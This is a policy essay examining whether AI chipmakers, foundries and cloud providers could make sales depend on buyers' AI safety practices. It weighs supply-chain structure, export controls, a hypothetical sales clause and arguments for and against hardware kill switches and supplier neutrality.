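# Chipmakers and Foundries as Private Enforcers of AI Safety Conditions

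## How AI chips reach their users and where a supplier can attach conditions

AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips working together in one data centre. A few companies design the chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and a developer that cannot get them cannot train a large model. People who study AI governance have therefore long seen the chip trade as a place to enforce rules. They usually have a government in mind as the enforcer, but chip companies could in principle enforce rules themselves by refusing to sell to buyers whose safety practices fall short, or by selling to them on worse terms.

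There are roughly three views on the role chip suppliers should play in AI safety. Some people think suppliers should attach safety conditions to their sales. Others think suppliers should stay neutral about what customers do with a lawful product. A third group thinks the state should set the conditions and suppliers should only check that customers meet them. Each view makes assumptions about who sells what to whom, and the route from a chip's designer to the company that trains a model on it is longer than headlines about Nvidia and OpenAI suggest.

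### From the designer to the developer

One example is Rubin, the newest data-centre chip from Nvidia, the American market leader. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer built around Rubin chips. Nvidia designed the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Its annual report (Nvidia, 2026) names the firms that do the physical work and many of the firms that end up with the product. The table lists them in order, with some of the links that matter later.

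| Step | Main firms | Whom they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia; also AMD, Google, Amazon | Foundries, memory makers, packaging firms, and buyers of the finished product |
| Foundry (makes the chip to the designer's plans) | TSMC, Samsung | The chip designer |
| High-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that sits beside the processor) | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | The chip designer |
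| Packaging firm (joins processor and memory, tests the result) | Amkor, SPIL; TSMC does much of this itself | The chip designer or the foundry |
| Server maker | Foxconn (Hon Hai), Wistron, Dell | The chip designer on one side, the data-centre owner on the other |
| Compute provider (rents out computing power) | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle; neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale | Server makers or the chip designer; its own tenants |
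| Frontier developer (trains the most capable models) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google | Compute providers, and sometimes the chip designer |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* treats Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading American designers, and identifies logic wafers (which do the computing), memory and advanced packaging as critical inputs. The firms that supply these inputs deal with the designer. TSMC makes Rubin chips because Nvidia orders them, but the order gives TSMC no relationship with the cloud company that will house the chips or the developer that will rent them. The law already requires foundries to ask some questions about the designers they serve, but asking about the customers of a designer's customers would be a much bigger step.

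In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through the direct ones. Server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations) are direct customers. Cloud companies and AI model developers can be either. Nvidia has to estimate how much of its revenue comes from a given indirect customer, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

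The location of end customers also has to be estimated, because Nvidia reports revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered. Chips sold to a Taiwanese firm that builds servers for a data centre in Texas therefore count as a Taiwanese sale. Nvidia estimated in *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026 belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe.

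A developer that rents its computing power is one more contract removed from the chipmaker. Nvidia estimated in its report for the quarter to April that one "AI research and deployment company", which it did not name, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company's support for Anthropic's expansion came through Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and others. A Rubin chip that reaches Anthropic through CoreWeave may therefore pass through four agreements, of which Anthropic signs only the last: TSMC with Nvidia, Nvidia with a server maker, the server maker with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave with Anthropic.

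Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the US Senate much the same account in December 2026. He described a "very complicated" supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who add other companies' components and sell the machines on to data centres or cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Huang was explaining how chips come to be smuggled and had an obvious interest in stressing the complexity, but his description fits what Nvidia had been telling its shareholders for months.

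Nvidia has lately been building ties to developers through guarantees and investments, and a guarantor or shareholder can ask for things that a distant component supplier cannot. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia disclosed guarantees, capped at $105 billion, covering part of the lease and power payments for a planned data-centre campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and it will house only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantee, however, is an agreement with the landlord, SB Energy, and not with OpenAI. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments at the end of that quarter, and it had disclosed in its previous quarterly report that its recent investments included developers who may use its chips through the cloud.

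Google is an exception because it develops its own AI chips, with help from the American chip designer Broadcom, rents them out through its cloud business, and trains frontier models on them. When Google trains a model on these chips, it is the lead chip designer, the compute provider and the frontier developer, so any condition it put on their use would be one it set for itself. Broadcom, the foundry and the memory makers would still be outside suppliers.

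### Safety conditions and export-control conditions

A *safety condition* is a term of sale that depends on how the buyer develops, tests, secures or releases AI models. An *export-control condition* is a term the supplier sets to satisfy trade-security law, and it depends on who the buyer is, where the chips go or who uses them. The two are easy to confuse because a supplier could enforce both with the same tools, and nearly all the experience so far is with export controls.

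The licence that the US government granted Nvidia in February 2026 is a clear example of export conditions. It allows the company to ship small numbers of the H200, an older AI chip, to specific customers in China, and every chip must first go through an inspection in the United States. The licence does not depend on whether those customers test their models for dangerous abilities.

The best examples of safety conditions are still proposals. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, suggested that anyone using large numbers of advanced chips should have to prove that the models they train meet certain safety and security standards, such as a limit on how much larger each new model could be than the last one that evaluators had verified as safe. The proposal was meant for a regulator, but a chip designer could make it a term of sale by withholding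 its next generation of chips from a developer until the developer showed that its current model passed the evaluators' tests.

Export-control conditions and safety conditions can affect different buyers. An American company whose ownership raises no concerns, and which keeps all its chips in Ohio, would be unaffected by an export-control condition. If it released a powerful model without testing it, however, it would be exactly the kind of buyer a safety condition is meant to restrain. A laboratory in a restricted country would still need an export licence even if its testing programme met any reasonable safety condition.

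Some export conditions overlap with safety conditions. Nvidia says in its annual report that export licences can carry burdensome conditions on the "installation, maintenance, and use" of its products, and conditions on use come close to safety conditions. Such cases are best sorted by what the buyer has to do. A requirement that a foreign developer test its model before release would be a safety condition even if it came in an export licence, while a requirement to let inspectors count the chips would not.

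A supplier that turns away a buyer it suspects of smuggling shows that it can stop a shipment, but not that it could judge a developer's testing or would want to. Export rules specify countries and numerical thresholds for chip performance, while a safety condition needs a standard for safe development. The *Asterisk* essay conceded that a scheme to govern chips is only as good as the standards it enforces.

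### The forms a condition can take

The bluntest form is to *refuse the sale*. Nvidia has done this on export-control grounds. Huang told senators that the company grew suspicious of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to buyers in China who are not allowed to have them; both Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. Refusal binds only the firm that refuses, so a buyer on the list can still try distributors and server makers further down the supply chain, or rent from a cloud provider. Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, reported that Huang blamed a multi-tiered global supply chain for the smuggling. A blacklisted frontier developer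 could try to buy through the same tiers, and could do so lawfully unless a contract or rule prohibited it.

A *contract term* lets the sale go ahead in return for a promise. Because the designer often has no contract with the developer, each company would have to impose the term on its own customer, from Nvidia to the server maker, then to the compute provider, then to the tenant. The term could be weakened or dropped at each step. The contract between the compute provider and its tenant matters most, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers are well placed to enforce rules at that point. They list four things a provider could do: secure the infrastructure, keep records of who uses how much computing power, verify customers and their activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can cut off a customer at any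 time during the rental, whereas a chip designer has normally handed over the chips by then. However, their proposal would place legal obligations on compute providers rather than rely on a chipmaker's contract.

A supplier can also attach conditions through *priority in the queue*, but only while chips are scarce, as they are now. Nvidia disclosed supply constraints in its report for the quarter to July 2026, and its commitments to buy supplies and capacity had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. TrendForce's market-research report *AI Server Boom Reshapes Global Supply Chain* identifies the bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, the packaging method that joins memory to processor. A supplier with more orders than chips already has to decide who gets them first, so giving safer developers an earlier place would depart less from normal business than refusing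 to sell. A delay of some months could still hurt a developer considerably in a fast-moving field. Outsiders would also find it harder to see than a refusal, which could be an advantage or a drawback.

*Access to software and support* brings a chip designer closest to the developer. In describing its business, Nvidia lists CUDA, the programming platform that runs on all its graphics processors, and a suite of paid software licences on top of it. Its engineers also work with developers of large models to improve how those models train and run. These relationships bypass the server maker and the cloud company and continue after delivery, so a supplier could withdraw help from a developer that broke a promise. The effect would depend on how well the developer's own engineers, who are very good at the best-funded companies, could manage without that help.

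Finally, a designer can build a *technical limit* into the chip itself. Nvidia has designed chips for China that stay under the limits export rules set on measures such as total processing performance (computing speed, weighted by the size of the numbers the chip handles) and memory bandwidth. Such a limit needs no contract because it is part of the chip, but it slows careful and careless developers alike. To make the hardware respond to safety practices, a designer would need something more like the method that Yonadav Shavit suggested while a doctoral researcher at Harvard, which the *Asterisk* essay describes. In this method, the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its computations, and an inspector later checks the snapshots against what the developer had declared it would train.

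### Who decides on a condition

The same form of condition can have different origins. A supplier may choose it independently, for reasons of conscience, reputation or commercial calculation. Several suppliers may agree on it together, or the law may require it. The supplier's position is very different in each case, even though a refusal to sell looks the same to the buyer.

A company that acts alone bears the full cost and may lose the buyer to a rival. An agreement among suppliers would stop buyers from switching if enough suppliers joined, but competitors would then be deciding together whom to serve, which is the sort of thing competition law exists to prevent. The *Asterisk* essay suggests that an industry association might run a registry of who owns each advanced chip, which would be a milder form of cooperation, though its author thought a government agency was more likely to run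 it. A legal duty applies the same rule to all suppliers within the law's reach and moves the hard judgements about what counts as safe to a legislature or agency.

Some cases involve both a legal duty and a company's own judgment. Export law was a basis for Nvidia's decision to stop shipping to Megaspeed, but by Huang's account, Nvidia's lawyer acted on the company's own suspicion. Much of the work of private enforcers consists of applying a general legal duty to a particular case without being able to see all the facts.

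Whether chip suppliers could enforce safety conditions depends on how badly developers need their particular chips, what a supplier can find out about its customers' customers, and what competition law allows. Whether suppliers would choose to enforce them is a separate question. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres, so any condition with real force would fall on the customers who provide about 93 percent of its revenue.

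## The case for making chip sales depend on safety practices

In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI, told the Financial Times that the US government should require every buyer of Nvidia's chips to agree to safety commitments. He said buyers should sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Inflection, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had made at the White House that July, and should probably have to accept more. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*, describes the White House commitments as including rigorous testing of models before release, investment in cybersecurity, and measures to reveal when content is AI-generated.

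Suleyman was asking the government to write and impose the rule, with Nvidia's products as leverage. Nvidia, which had joined a funding round for Inflection that June, declined to comment. Suleyman himself put the odds of Washington passing AI legislation at "very low". If developers need the chips badly enough to accept a government's terms, they might accept the same terms from the chipmaker, which would not have to wait for Congress.

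### Why act through chips

Much of the reasoning behind this position comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper rates four inputs to AI development (computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect the input, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how concentrated its supply is. Computing power rates high on all four properties, and none of the other inputs rates high on any. The paper addresses "policymakers", by which it means decision-makers at AI companies as well as governments, so its argument extends to suppliers.

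Computing power is *detectable* because the chips for a large training run sit together in buildings with very large power supplies. Sastry and colleagues estimate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A government might find such a site from satellite images or power permits, but a supplier could use its order records to identify the few customers able to train a frontier model and question only them. However, knowing where a data centre is and who owns it does not reveal which models its users are training.

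The second property, *excludability*, makes a penalty possible. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever has it can keep others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Because chips are excludable, a supplier can withhold them from a careless developer or deliver them late. A chip designer loses that power on delivery, so its strongest leverage comes from chips it has not yet shipped.

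Chips can be counted and their speed and memory are specified, so a supplier can write a threshold into a contract and both sides can tell when the buyer has crossed it. The talent of a research team is much harder to measure. The supplier's main concern is danger, and computing power is only a proxy for it. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good proxy for general-purpose frontier models but not necessarily for narrow systems, some of which could be dangerous without needing many chips.

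Finally, supply is *concentrated*, so a developer that loses one supplier has few others to try. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90 percent in 2020, and Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the chip supply chain, where many steps have only one manufacturer, with the nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods that supplier states control has between 6 and 59. Without concentration, the other three properties would be of little use to a supplier, because a buyer could take its order elsewhere. Concentration is also the property most likely to change, and these market shares are already several years old.

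Another reason to act during development is that training a frontier model takes a large cluster. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, and copies can spread through publication or theft. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models cannot protect against the most severe risks without rules on their development as well. They mention withholding computing power from those who violate norms as one means of enforcement, but do not recommend it, and they differ considerably among themselves over which of their policy ideas would be desirable.

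### Licences that expire and other proposals

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, wants it to be possible to deny buyers the use of chips even after delivery. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed that high-end chips should run only under a time-limited licence. The chip would check for a valid licence each time it started up, and would not start without one. Its owner would have to renew the licence about every six months.

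Foster's immediate concern was smuggling to China, but he also had a larger purpose. He expects that owners of large clusters will eventually have to report what they do with them, and the licensing body could enforce that duty when licences come up for renewal. In his example, Elon Musk decides he no longer has to report, and the licensing body raises the matter at his next renewal. Foster said international conferences on AI safety would then "mean something", because delegates would be discussing the conditions for a licence to operate chips.

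Under Foster's plan, governments would set those conditions. He suggested dividing the cryptographic key that issues licences among six countries that control critical steps in chip production, so that any four of them together could grant a licence. The chip companies would build the mechanism. But the licensor would not have to be a state, and a chip designer that built such a mechanism could in principle set its own conditions for renewal.

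Congress has been more cautious than Foster. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he planned to seek rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, the second being technically harder. The Chip Security Act, which he and his allies introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify a chip's location but only a study of time-limited licences. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, points to a provision that bars interpreting it as requiring a kill switch.

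Another proposal, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), relies more on manufacturers' own choice. It calls for a "safety-conditioned export framework", in which chips would carry tamper-resistant modules that auditors could check wherever the chips ended up. The paper describes the technology as a smaller obstacle than persuading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part before governments compel them. It suggests that development banks and dedicated funds subsidise trials in public services such as health and education. It also argues that one multilateral standard would be better for the companies than several separate sets of rules. That is a reason to prefer one rule to many, but a much weaker reason to volunteer for a safety rule when no government has imposed one.

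### Why a supplier might not wait for the law

The simplest argument for voluntary action is that chipmakers can move faster than Congress. In December 2025, seven months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November 2026, the Act was still one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *Media Monitor* also relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the tracking his bill requires. He did not ask why they were not doing so voluntarily. The episode shows that a chipmaker may not want to act even when it can.

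Nvidia already has much of the staff and many of the procedures it would need to enforce a safety condition. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive described a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that tighter vetting left more than half of its previous customers in the region without clearance to buy. This vetting is aimed at smugglers, but the same team could also ask whether a buyer has published a safety framework, which would be fairly easy to check.

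A supplier's terms can also apply across borders. A safety law normally binds developers within one jurisdiction, and some countries that import many chips have no effective law of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples. It proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which access to the newest chips would depend on effective regulation of frontier AI. Without any treaty, a chip designer could put the same safety condition in its contracts in Abu Dhabi and in Texas. These conditions would add most where a sale needs no export licence, as within the United States.

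A sales condition would also apply to developers who would never volunteer. The White House commitments began with seven willing companies, and a careless developer could avoid them by not joining, but it still needs chips. Suleyman's plan relied on that need, and the condition would work the same way if Nvidia itself imposed it.

Some safety-minded developers might welcome such a condition. According to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, leading laboratories want a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight that they say they cannot arrange alone. Each has reason to fear that a rival will get ahead while it spends months on testing. A supplier that put the same duties in every large buyer's contract would reduce that fear, but a single exemption for a favoured customer would bring it back.

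Huang has accepted the principle in an extreme case. When an interviewer asked him in October 2026 whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." He added that Nvidia would talk to the customer first and that there was a limit to how far it would judge other companies' use of its technology (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, 2026).

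### An illustrative sales clause

Huang's answer leaves customers guessing what would count as unsafe and how much warning they would get. A written contract term could settle both in advance. The following clause is a hypothetical example.

> *Illustrative clause.* A buyer of more than 10,000 AI chips, counting purchases by its affiliates, shall publish a safety framework, admit an outside evaluator before each major model release, and report serious incidents. If the buyer breaches any of these duties, the supplier shall place it at the back of the queue for the next generation of chips.

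The threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. The *Asterisk* essay put the price of an advanced AI chip at $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023, so 10,000 of them would have cost $100 million to $400 million. A safety framework is a document explaining which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The outside evaluation has to happen before release because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

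The three duties are deliberately narrow, so the supplier would only have to check whether the buyer had published the framework, given the evaluator access and reported its incidents, not decide whether a model was safe. This partly addresses Huang's reluctance to judge other companies. Meeting the duties would also take more than signing a pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored Nvidia and other companies on what they had done. Nvidia had published safety results for one of its own language models, but the study gave it no credit for reporting safety evaluations because those results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A supplier that imposed the clause would probably have to meet its terms too.

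The clause has gaps that a real contract would need to fill. It does not define a major release or a serious incident, or state who receives the reports. A developer could publish an empty framework and ignore everything the evaluator found without breaching the clause. If the buyer is a compute provider that trains no models, it would have to pass the duties on to its tenants.

Because the penalty affects only future deliveries, it needs no special hardware and the buyer's existing chips keep running. It depends on chips staying scarce, and Huang said in October that demand would exceed the supply of components for years. Legislators have already considered regulating whom chipmakers serve first, through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made them give domestic customers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. Lawfare reports that the bill passed the Senate, but that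 negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

### Small and older stocks of chips

One objection is that a developer could escape the clause by staying under 10,000 chips or by continuing to use chips it already owns. The exemption for small developers is intentional. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such scheme, partly to protect privacy, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* agrees. Covering small developers too would be far more intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A threshold of 10,000 H100s is 625 times as high. States might be able to find and monitor clusters as small as those the treaty covers, but a chip company could not do so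 through sales contracts.

A developer could also try to combine many weak processors. The *Asterisk* essay roughly estimated that matching the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 10,000 MacBook Pro laptops running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, at a time when training the model in the normal way would have cost less than $1 million. The estimate also ignores the slow connections between the laptops, which made the arrangement unworkable in practice. According to the essay, determined developers might one day accept the inefficiency, but ordinary intelligence work would probably detect an effort on that scale.

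Large stocks of older data-centre chips are a more serious problem, since many developers have them and the clause cannot take them away. But nobody can stockpile chips that do not exist yet, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* observes that even the current generation is hard to hoard. A developer at the back of the queue could keep training on its old chips while its competitors moved to faster ones. That would hurt a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it would hardly penalise one content to remain a generation behind.

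The objection will also get stronger with time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so a stock of chips too small to train a dangerous model today may be enough in a few years. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main limits of governing AI through computing power and advise regulators to review periodically which technologies they control. A supplier would also have to review its threshold, and each time it lowered the threshold, its safety conditions would apply to more customers with less money to spend on evaluators.

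## The case for neutral suppliers, and what chipmakers say about their responsibility

A neutral supplier sells a lawful product to any lawful buyer and leaves its use to the buyer and the law. Chip companies seldom call themselves neutral, but most of what they publish comes close to this position. They promise to follow export law and condemn misuse, but they do not claim to supervise what customers do with their chips. Nvidia made the fullest argument along these lines in an August 2025 blog post opposing controls built into chips.

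### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* addressed both the Chinese government and the US Congress. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no hidden switches. In Washington, Bill Foster was promoting his plan for chips that could be tracked and stopped from starting up, and Nvidia told Congress that its chips should never contain such switches. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes both disputes.

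The case for neutral suppliers begins with the variety of uses for chips. Nvidia points out that its graphics processors run MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. A switch in every chip would expose all of these users to risk to restrain a few. This argument fits Nvidia's whole product range, but it applies much less to the products that matter for frontier AI. Racks of Rubin chips are not used in casino machines, and a rule that applied only above 10,000 AI chips would exempt almost every hospital.

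Large data centres, however, have mixed uses. A compute provider may rent the same cluster to a drug company one month and a frontier developer the next. A switch that disabled the cluster would affect both tenants, while a contract can set different terms for each.

Nvidia next argues that any built-in control is a security flaw. It says good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single failure brings down the system, and that a kill switch is a single point of failure by design. Its example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption but gave the government access through key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system. Nvidia also points to the quick response by governments and companies to Spectre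 and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in ordinary processors, and concludes that the law rightly expects companies to fix such weaknesses rather than create them.

This is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. The ability to shut down thousands of AI data centres would be an obvious target for a hostile state, and announcing the switch would not make it safer. Dividing the licensing key among six countries, as Foster proposes, would make it harder to steal, but a quarrel among the key-holders could leave honest owners with chips that will not start.

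The argument is weaker against other controls. A chip that only reports its location cannot switch off a hospital scanner, though it may raise privacy problems. A start-up licence need not reveal any data, unlike the Clipper Chip, which let a government read private messages. The Clipper Chip is a good reason to distrust keys held in one place, but it does not show that every hardware check is a vulnerability.

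Finally, Nvidia objects to controls that can disable chips "without user knowledge and consent". Some advocates compare a kill switch to the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, but Nvidia replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. It instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer should not be driving. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fits the principle of user consent because customers choose whether to use it.

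Few of these objections apply to an open contract term. The buyer knows about the term and has to sign it, and it adds nothing to the chip that a hacker could attack. The dealer in Nvidia's analogy interferes with a car already on the road, whereas a supplier that delays the next delivery is more like a dealer who refuses to sell a second car to a customer who broke the terms of the first sale.

Two worries do carry over. A safety condition can create a security risk, because an outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model could leak it. Consent also means less when the buyer has few alternatives. A developer might sign almost anything to get Nvidia's chips, but that is equally true of the export compliance terms Nvidia already requires.

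### What company policies say about customers

Nvidia's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) is less neutral than its blog post. The company admits that it cannot "vet and restrict all potential future uses" of a general-purpose system, because owners can reprogram computers, and that it cannot monitor its processors in the field. But it reserves the right to decline business that conflicts with the policy or would "otherwise expose NVIDIA or third parties to unacceptable risk of harm". It promises that if it learns a business partner is using its products in connection with human-rights abuses, it will restrict or stop business until it has "high confidence" that this is no longer happening.

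The policy calls AI the most profound technological shift of the era, but it does not cover how customers test, secure or release AI models. Still, its clause on harm to third parties is broad enough to cover a careless developer. If Nvidia learned that a customer was about to release a model that could help people make biological weapons, it could refuse the customer's next order under the existing policy. But the policy does not define an unacceptable risk or require Nvidia to look into how customers develop their models.

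According to the same document, Nvidia asks more of its suppliers than of its customers. It expects suppliers to follow the Responsible Business Alliance's code of conduct, monitors them through the alliance's assessment programme, and works with them to correct failures. It screens customers against US government lists, requires them to obey export law and "expects" them to respect human rights. TSMC also has a supplier code of conduct, but it covers only the firms TSMC buys from, not the chip designers that are its customers. An auditor could visit a large data centre as well as a supplier's factory, since both stay in one place, though Nvidia could argue that a chip's use can change overnight.

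In a May 2024 response published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks companies' conduct, Nvidia (2024) restated its position that its products are general-purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes and that customers must comply with US law, including restrictions on end use. This position is close to pure neutrality, because Nvidia enforces only the restrictions set by law.

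AMD and Intel have told the US Senate that they go further than the law requires. In Rittener (2024), *Written Testimony of Jeff Rittener*, Intel's chief trade officer described an internal list of parties the company does not want to do business with "even where not prohibited by law". A firm can get on the list for being a credit risk, threatening Intel's reputation, or refusing to certify that it will not forward products to Russia. In Scurry (2024), *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*, AMD's chief compliance officer said that AMD turns down some legal sales and that it stopped supplying one company that would not or could not document how it used AMD's chips.

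The hearing was about Russian weapons, and neither witness mentioned customers' AI safety practices. But AMD has already asked a buyer about the use of its chips and ended the relationship when it got no satisfactory answer, which is what a safety condition would require of a supplier.

In September 2023, Nvidia joined the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety, which apply to models that the signatory itself develops. Nvidia develops some models, so the commitments covered those, but in joining it did not promise to ask anything of the developers who buy its chips. Mustafa Suleyman wanted the commitments extended to those buyers.

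### Jensen Huang on risk and the calls to slow down

Huang speaks much more bluntly than his company does in its policies. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he questioned limiting AI development to a few actors and said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). He added that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it openly and not "in a dark room" (AI News). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never made the claim Huang attributed to him, and Amodei angrily denied in a podcast the next month that he wanted to control the industry (Fortune).

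In March 2026 Huang was still fairly conciliatory. Asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)). By May he was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex" (Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (2026)). In July he told Axios that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). He also wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy and, when asked, said he feared the administration could overcorrect (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026)).

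Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others then called for pacing frontier development so that oversight could catch up. Huang's answers have not been entirely consistent. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. President Trump telephoned him while Huang was onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, to call AI fears a hoax. Dina reports that Huang did not adopt the word, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* presents him as agreeing.

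On 18 September, Huang urged companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" and put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He also told CBS that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, a qualification that Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* includes. Within two weeks, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings at the White House, according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (2026).

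Huang's October statement that he would cut off an irresponsible developer came after all this, and it is barely compatible with his earlier position. He seems to think that each company should judge whether its own product is ready, and that a supplier should step in only when a customer is plainly reckless. He rejects the premise behind most proposed safety conditions, which is that competent, well-meaning developers might also need outside checks. Nvidia also sells to both sides of the argument, with Anthropic and OpenAI as major customers, and a slowdown in frontier training could reduce its orders. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to volunteer for a strict condition while Huang runs it, although its commercial interests don't make him wrong about the risk.

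### Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested the same stance with much simpler chips. On 8 July 2024 a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile hit Kyiv's largest children's hospital. Missiles of this type need American electronics, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had been investigating since September 2023 how four American chipmakers' products kept reaching Russia. An expert from the Kyiv School of Economics told the subcommittee that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, of which 2,007 were of American origin. In another count, of nearly 2,500 components, the four companies had made more than 40 percent. Army Technology put the shares at about 16 percent for Analog Devices, 15 percent for Texas Instruments, and 5 percent each for AMD and Intel.

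Texas Instruments stopped selling to Russia in February 2022, before the law required it to, and Intel and AMD also withdrew after the invasion. The companies argued that they had limited responsibility for chips that third parties had diverted. In Thompson (2024), *Statement of Shannon Thompson*, a lawyer for Texas Instruments explained that the same simple transceiver can carry signals in an air-conditioning system or between a cruise missile and its wings. Texas Instruments makes tens of billions of chips a year, some of which cost a few cents, and Russia was using models the company had started selling as early as 1993. Rittener said that Intel, like others in the industry, does not typically sell directly to end customers.

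These difficulties are real and resemble Nvidia's claim that it cannot monitor its processors in the field. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations nevertheless thought the companies could do far more. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), its report, called their efforts "abjectly lacking". It found that none of the four companies audited all its distributors' export controls every year, and that all except AMD had been slow to respond when outside investigators traced chips to them. The companies had blocked some suspicious buyers in 2024, but the subcommittee concluded that better checks would have caught those buyers sooner. It compared the companies with banks, which have to follow money through the financial system even though money is easier to substitute than a chip.

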